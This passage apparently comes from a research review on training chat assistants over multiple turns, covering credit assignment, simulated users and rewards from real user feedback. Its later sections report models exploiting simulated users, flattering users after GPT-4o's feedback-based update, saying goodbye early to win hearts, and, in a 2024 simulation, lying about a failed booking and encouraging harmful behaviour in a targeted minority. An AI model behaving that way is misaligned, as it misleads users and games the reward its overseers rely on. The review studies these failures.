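If a reply moves the user's three needs from (2, 3, 6) to (2, 4, 4), the distance falls from 7 to 6, so the reward is 1 even though the second need has grown. If the reward were based on the distance itself, a good reply would score poorly whenever earlier replies had left the user in a bad state.

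To include delayed effects, MICA also calculates a return R_t, which adds up the rewards from turn t onwards and discounts each by 5 per cent per turn. The policy holds four conversations from each opening. The program then combines two comparisons with equal weight:

A_t = 0.5 · (R_t − mean return at turn t) / SD + 0.5 · (r_t − mean reward) / SD

The first part compares the returns at the same turn number across the four conversations. The second compares the turn's immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in the group. Each SD is the standard deviation of the values being compared.

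Conversations at the same turn number can be in very different states. Suppose two conversations both end at a distance of 2, but before turn five one was at 8 and the other at 4. Ignoring the discount, the reply at turn five gets a return of 6 in the first conversation and 2 in the second. The reply in the first conversation may have a higher return only because the earlier replies were worse and left more room for improvement.

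The table gives scores on EMPA, a test with 30 simulated users, averaged over three training runs. Every trained model received the same turn-by-turn rewards, but GRPO summed them into one score per conversation. The "immediate rewards" version used each turn's reward without the return.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
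| Qwen3 8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

This is good evidence that how training distributes credit matters, because GRPO used the same information and did worse at every size. Immediate rewards account for part of the difference, and MICA's return and separate comparisons add another 4.6 to 7.9 points.

The evidence that MICA provides better emotional support is weaker. Training and testing used the same scoring system, although Qwen3-235B was the judge in training and Gemini 2.5 Pro in testing. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the EMPA scores by at most 2.7 points. But on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the four models gained only 1.3 to 4.2 points over their untrained versions. No humans rated the conversations. Clinicians in the *DistressBench*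 study barely agreed on how safe individual turns were, so a judge that scores every reply consistently isn't necessarily measuring something people would recognise.

Those scores also take a lot of compute. For the two smaller models, the judge took about 30 minutes on eight A100 chips for each training step. Zhang and colleagues call the need for feedback after every turn a key limitation, because such feedback is hard to get outside a simulation.

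Two other methods take the turn-level signal from the simulated user and need no extra judge. *EIBench* (2026) uses the changes the simulator already makes to the user's emotions and relationship with the model. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) rewards each reply based on the user's next reaction, alongside a verified reward for completing the task. A reaction is easy to assign to the preceding reply, but it may not reflect the reply's long-term value. For example, a user booking a flight may be briefly annoyed when asked which Portland they mean, even though the question helps them get the right flight.

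### A method from tool-using agents

Agents that search the web or run code face the same problem, often over dozens of steps. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACE* that a failed search can include many useful steps before the mistake that ruins it, and GRPO penalises all of them.

TRACE measures progress using the known right answer. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything found so far, and the program checks how probable the right answer has become. Let d be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus 0.1. The basic credit for a call is

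δ = log(d before / d after)

Suppose d falls from 5.0 to 2.5 after one search, stays there after a second, and falls to 0.5 when the agent opens a document. The three credits are 0.69, 0 and 1.61, which add up to log(5.0/0.5) = 2.30. This total depends only on the first and last values of d, so an agent can't increase it by adding useless searches.

But a search may find only a link, with the evidence appearing when the agent opens it. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and the credits of the next two. It adds this average, with a small weight, to GRPO's usual advantage for getting the answer right. Because of the averaging over later calls, the total no longer depends only on the start and end points.

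On BrowseComp-Plus, a 4B model's score rose from 7.2 to 30.0 with GRPO and to 35.6 with TRACE. A 30B model scored 8.4 before training, 36.4 with GRPO and 42.6 with TRACE. The final reward alone thus accounted for most of the improvement. Turn-level credit added about six points, and with it the 4B model also improved earlier in training.

The additional credit can hurt performance if it includes too many later calls. In tests of how many to include, the longest setting lowered the 4B model's score to 28.9, below plain GRPO. Ren and colleagues also found that extending credit further hurt performance. Both results come from single runs, but they fit the variance calculation, since later steps add noise.

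### What carries over to conversation

TRACE could work in a dialogue with one known short answer, such as a maths problem that the user reveals piece by piece. Even that isn't certain, because a similar signal did slightly worse than a single-turn reward model in Zhang, Knox and Choi's clarifying-question experiment. Tao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measure would be reliable for long or open-ended outputs, such as advice that has to suit a preference the user hasn't fully specified.

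An agent's environment is often repeatable too, since a program can restore a folder or a test website and try another action from the same state. CollabLLM estimates the value of a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation from it, but a real person can continue it only once.

Many agent tasks end with a result that a program can check, but a conversation may have no agreed outcome, and a user who stops writing may be satisfied, bored or interrupted. The developer therefore has to decide when to give the final score and whether a longer conversation is better or worse. The discount in IterPO favors quick agreements, and its conversations became shorter. In MICA, increasing the weight on long-term returns from zero to one lengthened the 7B model's test conversations from about 27 turns to 32. Both effects may suit their tasks, but a general assistant has to handle quick bookings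 as well as long emotional conversations.

The tests also cover very different lengths:

| Method | Other side of the exchange | Length |
|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | simulated user | up to 5 turns |
| MTPO (Education Dialogue) | simulated student | about 10–15 messages |
| IterPO | simulated negotiator | up to 10 messages |
| MICA | simulated user in distress | up to 30 turns in training, 45 in testing |
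| TRACE | search tools | up to 60 tool calls in training, 80 in testing |

Shani et al. and Jiang et al. give the lengths in the table in "turns", but their sample dialogues and the Craigslist procedure suggest that they count each side's message separately, so ten turns would be only five exchanges. By IterPO's last round, negotiations in most of the six tasks averaged three to five turns, so the trained model may have written only one or two replies. TRACE handled far longer sequences, but they involved no user. Of the dialogue methods in the table, only MICA went well beyond ten exchanges, and it relied on a judge's score after every reply.

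## Can a simulated user stand in for a person during training?

Simulated users can help train assistants that people prefer, but the gains seem to depend on how realistic the simulator is, and the most common kind isn't very realistic. Training a policy on its own conversations requires new user responses, because each version of the policy writes replies that no recorded user ever saw.

Paying people to act as users during training would be slow and expensive. The settings in *LOGIGEN* (2026) suggest that it trained customer-service agents for 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and eight conversations per task, or 512,000 conversations in total. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) paid people $10 per conversation with a writing assistant, and these conversations took 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 512,000 conversations would cost $5.1 million and take 242,000 hours, or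 about 120 years of full-time work for one person. Even with 512 people available around the clock, the run would take about 20 days, because each step can start only after the previous one ends.

A simulated user answers in seconds, but looking ahead to later turns multiplies the number of messages. Suppose the policy writes two candidate replies at each turn, and the program plays out three continuations from each candidate. The table shows how many replies the policy must write for one training conversation.

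| Length | No look-ahead | Two turns ahead | To the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 20 | 122 | 290 |
| 20 turns | 40 | 262 | 1,180 |

Each additional reply needs a simulated user message before it. At 300 tokens per reply and 50 per user message, looking two turns ahead adds about 36,000 generated tokens to a ten-turn conversation that would otherwise need about 6,000 tokens of replies. If the program always looks ahead a fixed number of turns, the number of generated tokens grows in proportion to the conversation's length. If it plays every continuation to the end, doubling the length roughly quadruples that number.

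### How CollabLLM scores a reply

CollabLLM uses a fixed window of this kind. For each candidate reply, it simulates three continuations of up to two turns, scores each resulting conversation, and takes the average:

reward = average of [ success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's score ]

Success is measured by comparing the result with a known solution, for example by running the code or checking a maths answer. The second term penalises long conversations. With λ at 0.0005, the value for code and maths, the penalty is half a point at 1,000 tokens and stops growing at 2,000. A judge model adds a score from 0 to 1 for engagement.

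Suppose the first two of the three continuations reach the right answer and the third fails. The three use 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, and the judge gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Their scores are then 1.4, 1.1 and 0.1, and the reply's reward is the average, 0.87.

GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a prompt to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and end the conversation once satisfied. Wu and colleagues used the rewards to choose good and bad replies for training Llama 3.1 8B, first on conversations prepared in advance and then on conversations the model generated itself. The table compares the version trained with online DPO to the untrained model and to the same model prompted to ask questions.

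| Measure | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report average gains over the prompted model of 18.5 per cent in task performance and 46.3 per cent in interactivity. The interactivity figure uses the untrained model as the baseline for maths; with the prompted model as the baseline throughout, it would be about 44 per cent. The share of problems solved rose by only two percentage points for code and four for maths. With 600 coding problems and 200 maths problems, each gain is about one standard error, so neither is convincing alone, although all three tasks improved.

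The interactivity gains are much larger, but the judge's instructions define a highly interactive assistant partly as one that asks all the relevant questions, and the training reward included a score for engagement. The model did learn to ask more questions. On a separate set of questions about short stories, the version trained on code asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent for the untrained model. It also asked more often when the question was clear, and its rate of direct answers to clear questions fell from 90 to 72 per cent.

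### The test with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 crowdworkers to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. After at least eight exchanges, 56.9 per cent of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3 per cent of those who used the untrained model. CollabLLM was highly engaging to 63.8 per cent of its users, and the untrained model to 42.6 per cent. People using CollabLLM also finished 10.4 per cent faster than those using the untrained model and 15.6 per cent faster than those using the prompted one.

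The main result, a 17.6 per cent increase in satisfaction, seems to be a rise of 17.6 percentage points, from 39.3 to 56.9 per cent. The percentages are consistent with about 60 people per assistant, so this difference has a margin of error of about 18 points. The result for engagement is somewhat clearer.

This is still important evidence, because real people preferred a model trained only with simulated ones. But the study's conditions resembled the simulation. Participants were told not to paste in all their notes at once, much as the simulator was prompted to start vaguely, and they had to complete at least eight exchanges. An assistant that asks many questions may do less well with people who want a quick answer. The study also tested only writing. It didn't include a model trained on single-turn rewards, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead to later turns.

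### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators. Both groups played customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. The agent was always GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's behaviour as a customer was typical of the differences they found:

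| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. Simulators also gave details earlier, such as order numbers. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 real conversations in 16 areas and similarly found that simulated users struggled to reproduce the friction that real users cause.

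A simulated user can also give roughly the right average success rate but the wrong rates for individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated user was 50 per cent. With American participants, the average was 45 per cent. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 31 per cent of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60 per cent of the time, it succeeded with people 39 per cent of the time. Some of this mismatch may be chance, since the simulated rates come from only five runs per task. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

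Success rates with people and simulators differed by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels for speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers (39 per cent, against 51). Training a policy with such a simulator therefore gives it little exposure to the users it already serves worst.

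Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62 per cent of the failures with real users to the user alone, compared with 40 per cent in simulation. Real users misunderstood instructions or followed them only partly. A policy trained with a more precise simulated user has fewer chances to learn how to recover from such mistakes.

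Simulated users also don't always stay in role. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered 61 per cent of the time. When the assistant offered to help with something else instead, GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29 per cent of cases. It also rarely ended a conversation where the real user had. Larger models weren't reliably better at playing the user. GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures.

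### Training a more realistic user

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to predict user messages in about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The model abandoned its question in only 5 per cent of cases. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in maths and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6 to 57.4.

They interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate, but no real users attempted these tasks. UserLM-8b also revealed less of the necessary information than the GPT simulators (about 76 per cent, against 85 to 87) and added demands in 44 per cent of conversations. Both behaviours could make the tasks harder without making them more realistic. In the τ-bench comparison, UserLM-8b behaved less like the human participants than many prompted models did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Its training on general chats may not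 have prepared it to play a customer with detailed instructions.

DIAL trains the simulator against a second model that tries to detect it. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, developed it for Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI:

1. They trained a 70B model to imitate users in up to 160,000 real sessions.
2. They trained an 8B model, the *discriminator*, to estimate after every user message the probability p that the session was real.
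3. They scored each simulated message by how much it changed the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A message that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 scores −1.39.
4. For the two worst messages in a session, the simulator wrote eight alternatives. If the best one had a positive score and the original a negative one, the two formed a training pair for DPO.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 twice more, each time with a discriminator trained on the latest simulator.

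Before this process, annotators could tell the simulated session from the real one in 67 per cent of pairs. After three rounds, this fell to 55 per cent, close to guessing. The simulators also became better at predicting which of 14 chatbots would make the most mistakes with real users. The correlation between simulated and real mistake rates rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, then fell to 0.78. With only 14 chatbots, the 95 per cent intervals for 0.53 (roughly 0 to 0.83) and 0.82 (roughly 0.51 to 0.94) overlap widely.

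The simulator remained easier to detect in long conversations. After the second round, the discriminator was right 54 per cent of the time when given one message and 76 per cent when given ten. Small peculiarities apparently accumulate, so a simulator that is convincing for three turns may no longer be convincing after twenty.

*TRACER* (2026) reports an even closer match from a 7B simulator. Annotators identified the human conversation 49.5 per cent of the time when the alternative came from this simulator, and over 98 per cent of the time when it came from a general language model. A simulator that passes such a test may still react unrealistically during training, when the policy may try replies unlike any in the simulator's data. Zhu and colleagues had not yet used DIAL to train a chatbot.

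### Does realism improve the trained assistant?

The most direct test is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of the same 3B assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. All four simulators started from the same 14B model. Three role-played users with increasingly elaborate set-ups, and the fourth was trained on the user turns of real conversations. Two judge models, which were given the user's goal, scored each conversation of up to five turns.

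They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. The percentages show how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Role-play from a prompt | 55.4% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% |
| Role-play with varied personalities | 61.3% |
| Trained on real users | 68.4% |

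WildBench may favour the simulator based on real users, since both draw on the same collection of chats, though not the same conversations. The study with 283 people doesn't have this problem. Participants preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real users to the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3 per cent of the time.

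Training with role-play therefore improved the assistant's score on an automated test, but people didn't notice the improvement. Using a larger role-playing model didn't clearly help, but enlarging the simulator trained on real users from 14B to 32B raised the WildBench win rate of the assistant trained with it to 75.0 per cent. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and editing. It made no significant difference in maths and code, where success depends more on solving the problem.

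CollabLLM's simulator was also a prompted model, yet people did prefer the assistant trained with it. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant and a different simulator. Their reward came entirely from judges, while CollabLLM's also depended on a known solution. Instructions also made CollabLLM's participants behave more like the simulator. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and no experiment has separated their effects.

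### Can a policy exploit its simulated user?

An unrealistic simulated user can mislead a policy even if the policy doesn't exploit flaws in the simulation. In the earlier example of the flight to Portland, booking at once scores 0.76 on average, and asking the clarifying question scores 0.9 if the user answers. If the simulated user always answers, the policy learns to ask. But if only 80 per cent of real users would answer and the rest would leave with a score of 0, asking would score 0.72 on average, and the policy should have booked at once.

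Training can also teach the policy to exploit whatever makes this particular simulator easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues argue that a simulator that agrees with the policy's mistakes encourages this. A policy might also exploit GPT-4o's tendency to drop its own question. In CollabLLM's document task, the simulator could see the finished target text, so a policy might learn to ask questions that draw out its wording, which a real user would not have. The risk is greater if the simulator also provides the reward, as in some runs in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026).

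*LOGIGEN* contains the clearest experiment. It trained a 32B agent twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer, once with the simulator's temperature at 0.1, which makes it predictable, and once at 1.0. The reward depended on whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the right state, so the agent couldn't earn it by flattering a judge.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, although it stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the role. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the first agent's.

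This is the pattern of over-optimisation, with a simulated user in place of a reward model. The paper suggests that the agent had learned phrases that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, but ordinary overfitting to one customer's style could also explain the curves. The experiment also compares one simulator with another rather than with real people. In the study by Suh and colleagues, training with role-play failed to help real users, but it didn't measurably harm them. The concern that exploiting a simulator makes a policy worse for people is therefore well supported, but these experiments haven't demonstrated it directly.

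### Checks that would detect it

Developers could detect overfitting to the simulated user by saving the policy at several points in training and having people talk to each version. If the simulated reward keeps rising while people's preference for the newer versions falls, training has gone too far. A test only at the end could miss this, because a policy that improved and then declined may still beat the untrained model.

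Testing a model with people costs far less than training it with them. Measuring a win rate to within four percentage points takes about 600 comparisons. If each comparison requires two conversations at $10 each, testing one saved version costs $12,000, compared with $5.1 million for the whole training run. Smaller groups of users need their own samples, because an overall average could hide a decline among speakers of one dialect.

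A second simulator from a different model family is a cheaper first check, and it would have revealed the decline in *LOGIGEN*. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the assistants trained with role-play also did much worse with the simulator based on real users. But two prompted models may share patience and politeness, so agreement between them is weak evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. If a policy is trained to ask questions, participants should also be free to stop at any time, since a study that requires eight exchanges can't show how many would have left after two.

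## Can the behaviour of real users supply the training signal?

Real users give feedback when they rate replies, rephrase requests that went wrong, and either continue a conversation or leave. This feedback has no annotation cost and can improve a model, but training models directly to win users' approval has led them to flatter users and say goodbye too early.

The behaviour of real users can reflect engagement (how much they use a chatbot), satisfaction (whether they like its replies) or benefit (whether it leaves them better off). A user who gets the right answer at once and leaves has benefited with very little engagement. Praise for a bad plan can satisfy users without benefiting them.

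### Chai's experiment in 2023

The company Chai runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, friends and mentors. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled the app's chatbot replies by what users did next. Under one label, a reply was good if the user kept talking, and under another, if the user didn't press the button for a new version. They trained a small reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then used best-of-n sampling, generating four replies to each message and sending the one the reward model scored highest.

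Each reward model served a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with one that had no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Conversation length and retention both measure engagement, but the label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. According to the paper's summary, conversations up to 70 per cent longer translated into over 30 per cent more retention, but in this experiment the reward model with the 30.3 per cent retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent.

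Star ratings helped less. Users gave the top rating 84 per cent of the time, and a reward model that predicted top ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10 per cent, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking top ratings. Engagement also depends on things other than the reply, as an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

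### Meta's production system

*CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. It tested each release for a week on randomly chosen users. Its engagement measures were *breadth*, which is how regularly people used the chatbot during the test, and *depth*, which is how much they used it if they used it at all.

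Even so, Meta's main training signal came from trained annotators rather than user behaviour. The annotators compared two replies and picked the more engaging one, either in recorded conversations or while chatting with the character themselves. Like user behaviour, their choices therefore reflected how engaging a reply was, not whether it would benefit the user. Meta trained two preference models on these choices, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B. One scores each reply separately and guides reinforcement learning. The other reads both replies and picks the better one, as a second check during evaluation.

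The preference models went out of date quickly. The September 2024 model chose correctly in 72.5 per cent of that month's comparisons from recorded conversations, but in only 57.2 per cent of October's. On comparisons from live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing. Adding the October comparisons to the training data raised accuracy on them to 72.1 per cent for recorded conversations and 64.4 per cent for live chats.

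Disagreement between annotators was a bigger problem in testing than in training. Meta had three people label the same pairs, then trained one preference model on a randomly chosen label for each pair and another only on pairs where all three agreed. Both were right about 71 per cent of the time on unanimous test pairs, up from 67 per cent before this training. When the test used one random label per pair, the improvement almost disappeared.

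### Why Meta used thumbs-up only to select data

Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, react with a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. Only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up were reliable enough to use, and Meta used them only to select data:

1. A model writes several replies to a recent message from a real conversation.
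2. The preference model scores them, and the two predictions serve as additional scores in the ranking.
3. The best reply joins the training set if its score is high enough.
4. The next version of the policy learns to imitate the selected replies.

Meta found these predictions unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning because of several biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
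- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions from others, such as image generation. A predictor can do well just by recognising the type of conversation.
- The user's mood from earlier turns affects the reaction to the latest reply.

The first bias is a credit assignment problem. In the flight example, the user would not give a thumbs-up to the question about which Portland they mean, but would give one to the booking that the question made possible. The last two biases make the score depend more on the conversation history and less on the latest reply.

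Selecting data carries less risk than reinforcement learning because it only picks among replies that existing models already produce.

### How recent must the histories be?

In reinforcement learning, Meta used last-turn training, which avoided the complexity of simulating whole conversations. It took the conversation histories from recent traffic to limit distribution shift. After the launch, a new version followed every three to six weeks.

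Meta tested whether recent histories mattered by training the same starting model twice, once on histories from the latest version's traffic and once on histories from earlier versions. In a test with real users, training on the recent histories produced 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth than training on the older ones.

This is rare evidence from real users that older histories make training less effective. But *CharacterFlywheel* doesn't report the age of the older histories or a margin of error for the gains, so it's unclear how soon a history becomes too old. The recent traffic may also have covered different characters and topics. And because both runs trained only the last reply, the experiment can't show whether training earlier turns would have worked better.

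A policy can also copy unwanted style from recent conversation histories. In another experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so using them couldn't increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns, and now cleans up histories before training.

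### The failure of version 12

The table shows the eight public versions. Breadth and depth are given as changes from the model then in use. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's. "Internal traffic" comes from people who tested the model for Meta.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Wins on user traffic | Wins on internal traffic |
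|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any version. On internal traffic, the rate was only 43.7 per cent. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent, a drop that was only just statistically significant (95 per cent interval −5.6 to −0.2 per cent).

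Meta attributed the failure to over-optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* also mentions excessive emoji use, but it reports emojis in 16.7 per cent of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2 per cent of version 10's.

Meta then decided that the reward model should prefer a new version to the old one less than 65 per cent of the time, ideally about 60 per cent, and that a large gap between this win rate on user traffic and on internal traffic is a warning sign. Meta reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, but version 14 reached 68.1 per cent on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, released before the limit existed, had also exceeded 65 per cent and done well. The gap between the two win rates identifies the failure of version 12 better, since it was 27 points for that version and at most 11 for the others. Neither rule has been tested much, because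 only one of the eight versions clearly failed.

Meta's main claim is that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. Seven improved breadth and seven improved depth, but only six improved both. The seven that improved breadth include version 12, whose gain of 0.05 per cent is indistinguishable from zero.

### Training for heart reactions

Another team at Meta did use a prediction of user reactions as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a heart. Hearts are a narrow measure of satisfaction, and only about 0.1 per cent of replies get one. The team then trained a 70B policy with this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on real users.

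| Weight on hearts | Hearts per reply | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies with "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. Both policies trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The policy with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing.

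Part of the 28 per cent could come from shorter conversations, because the measure is hearts per reply. If a user gives one heart per conversation, whatever its length, cutting the conversation from ten replies to eight raises the rate by 25 per cent, even though the user is no happier.

The heart predictor did work well for comparing models that hadn't trained against it. Across ten models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. This is another case of a reward model that works well for evaluation but causes problems when a policy trains against it.

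Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with engagement. Users whose share of replies with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that training a chatbot to attract hearts makes people come back more often.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user approval in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

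OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

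OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI published no measurements with this early assessment, so we don't know how much of the shift came from user feedback.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Its offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

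The user trial could hardly have corrected the new reward, because such trials also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings measure whether people are satisfied with a reply, not whether it benefits them, so a reply that people like but that is bad for them will score well on both the reward and the trial.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and then restored the previous version. It also promised to:

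- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when user trials look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first
- announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations.

According to the first account, OpenAI would also give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with replies that people enjoy at first and regret later, but delayed feedback makes credit assignment harder.

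### Manipulation in a 2024 simulation

The harm from training on user approval may be limited to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded encouragement. In another, a booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error and rewarded the model for saying it had succeeded. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour and to lie about the booking.

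They then changed the first scenario so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage only them, while treating the others appropriately.

Training on user approval favours a policy that can tell users apart. Suppose 98 per cent of users approve only of responsible advice and 2 per cent approve only of encouragement. A policy that gives everyone responsible advice gets 98 per cent approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2 per cent. A policy that tells the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets 100 per cent. An ordinary user trial would register the rise from 98 to 100 per cent as a small improvement.

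Safeguards had mixed results. Adding standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

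The experiment measured simulated satisfaction and used a judge model to detect harm. The simulated users had instructions to reward bad behaviour, so the results show what training can do if such users exist, but don't measure how common those users are. The conversations had only one or two turns. With up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm didn't clearly increase.

### What users write next

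Developers can learn more from a written reply than from a thumbs-up, because the reply can explain what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25 per cent of the messages contained praise. In 26.5 per cent, users tried again and gave some feedback, and after the fifth turn this share was 83 per cent. Long conversations may therefore be especially useful for training, although many are probably long because something went wrong.

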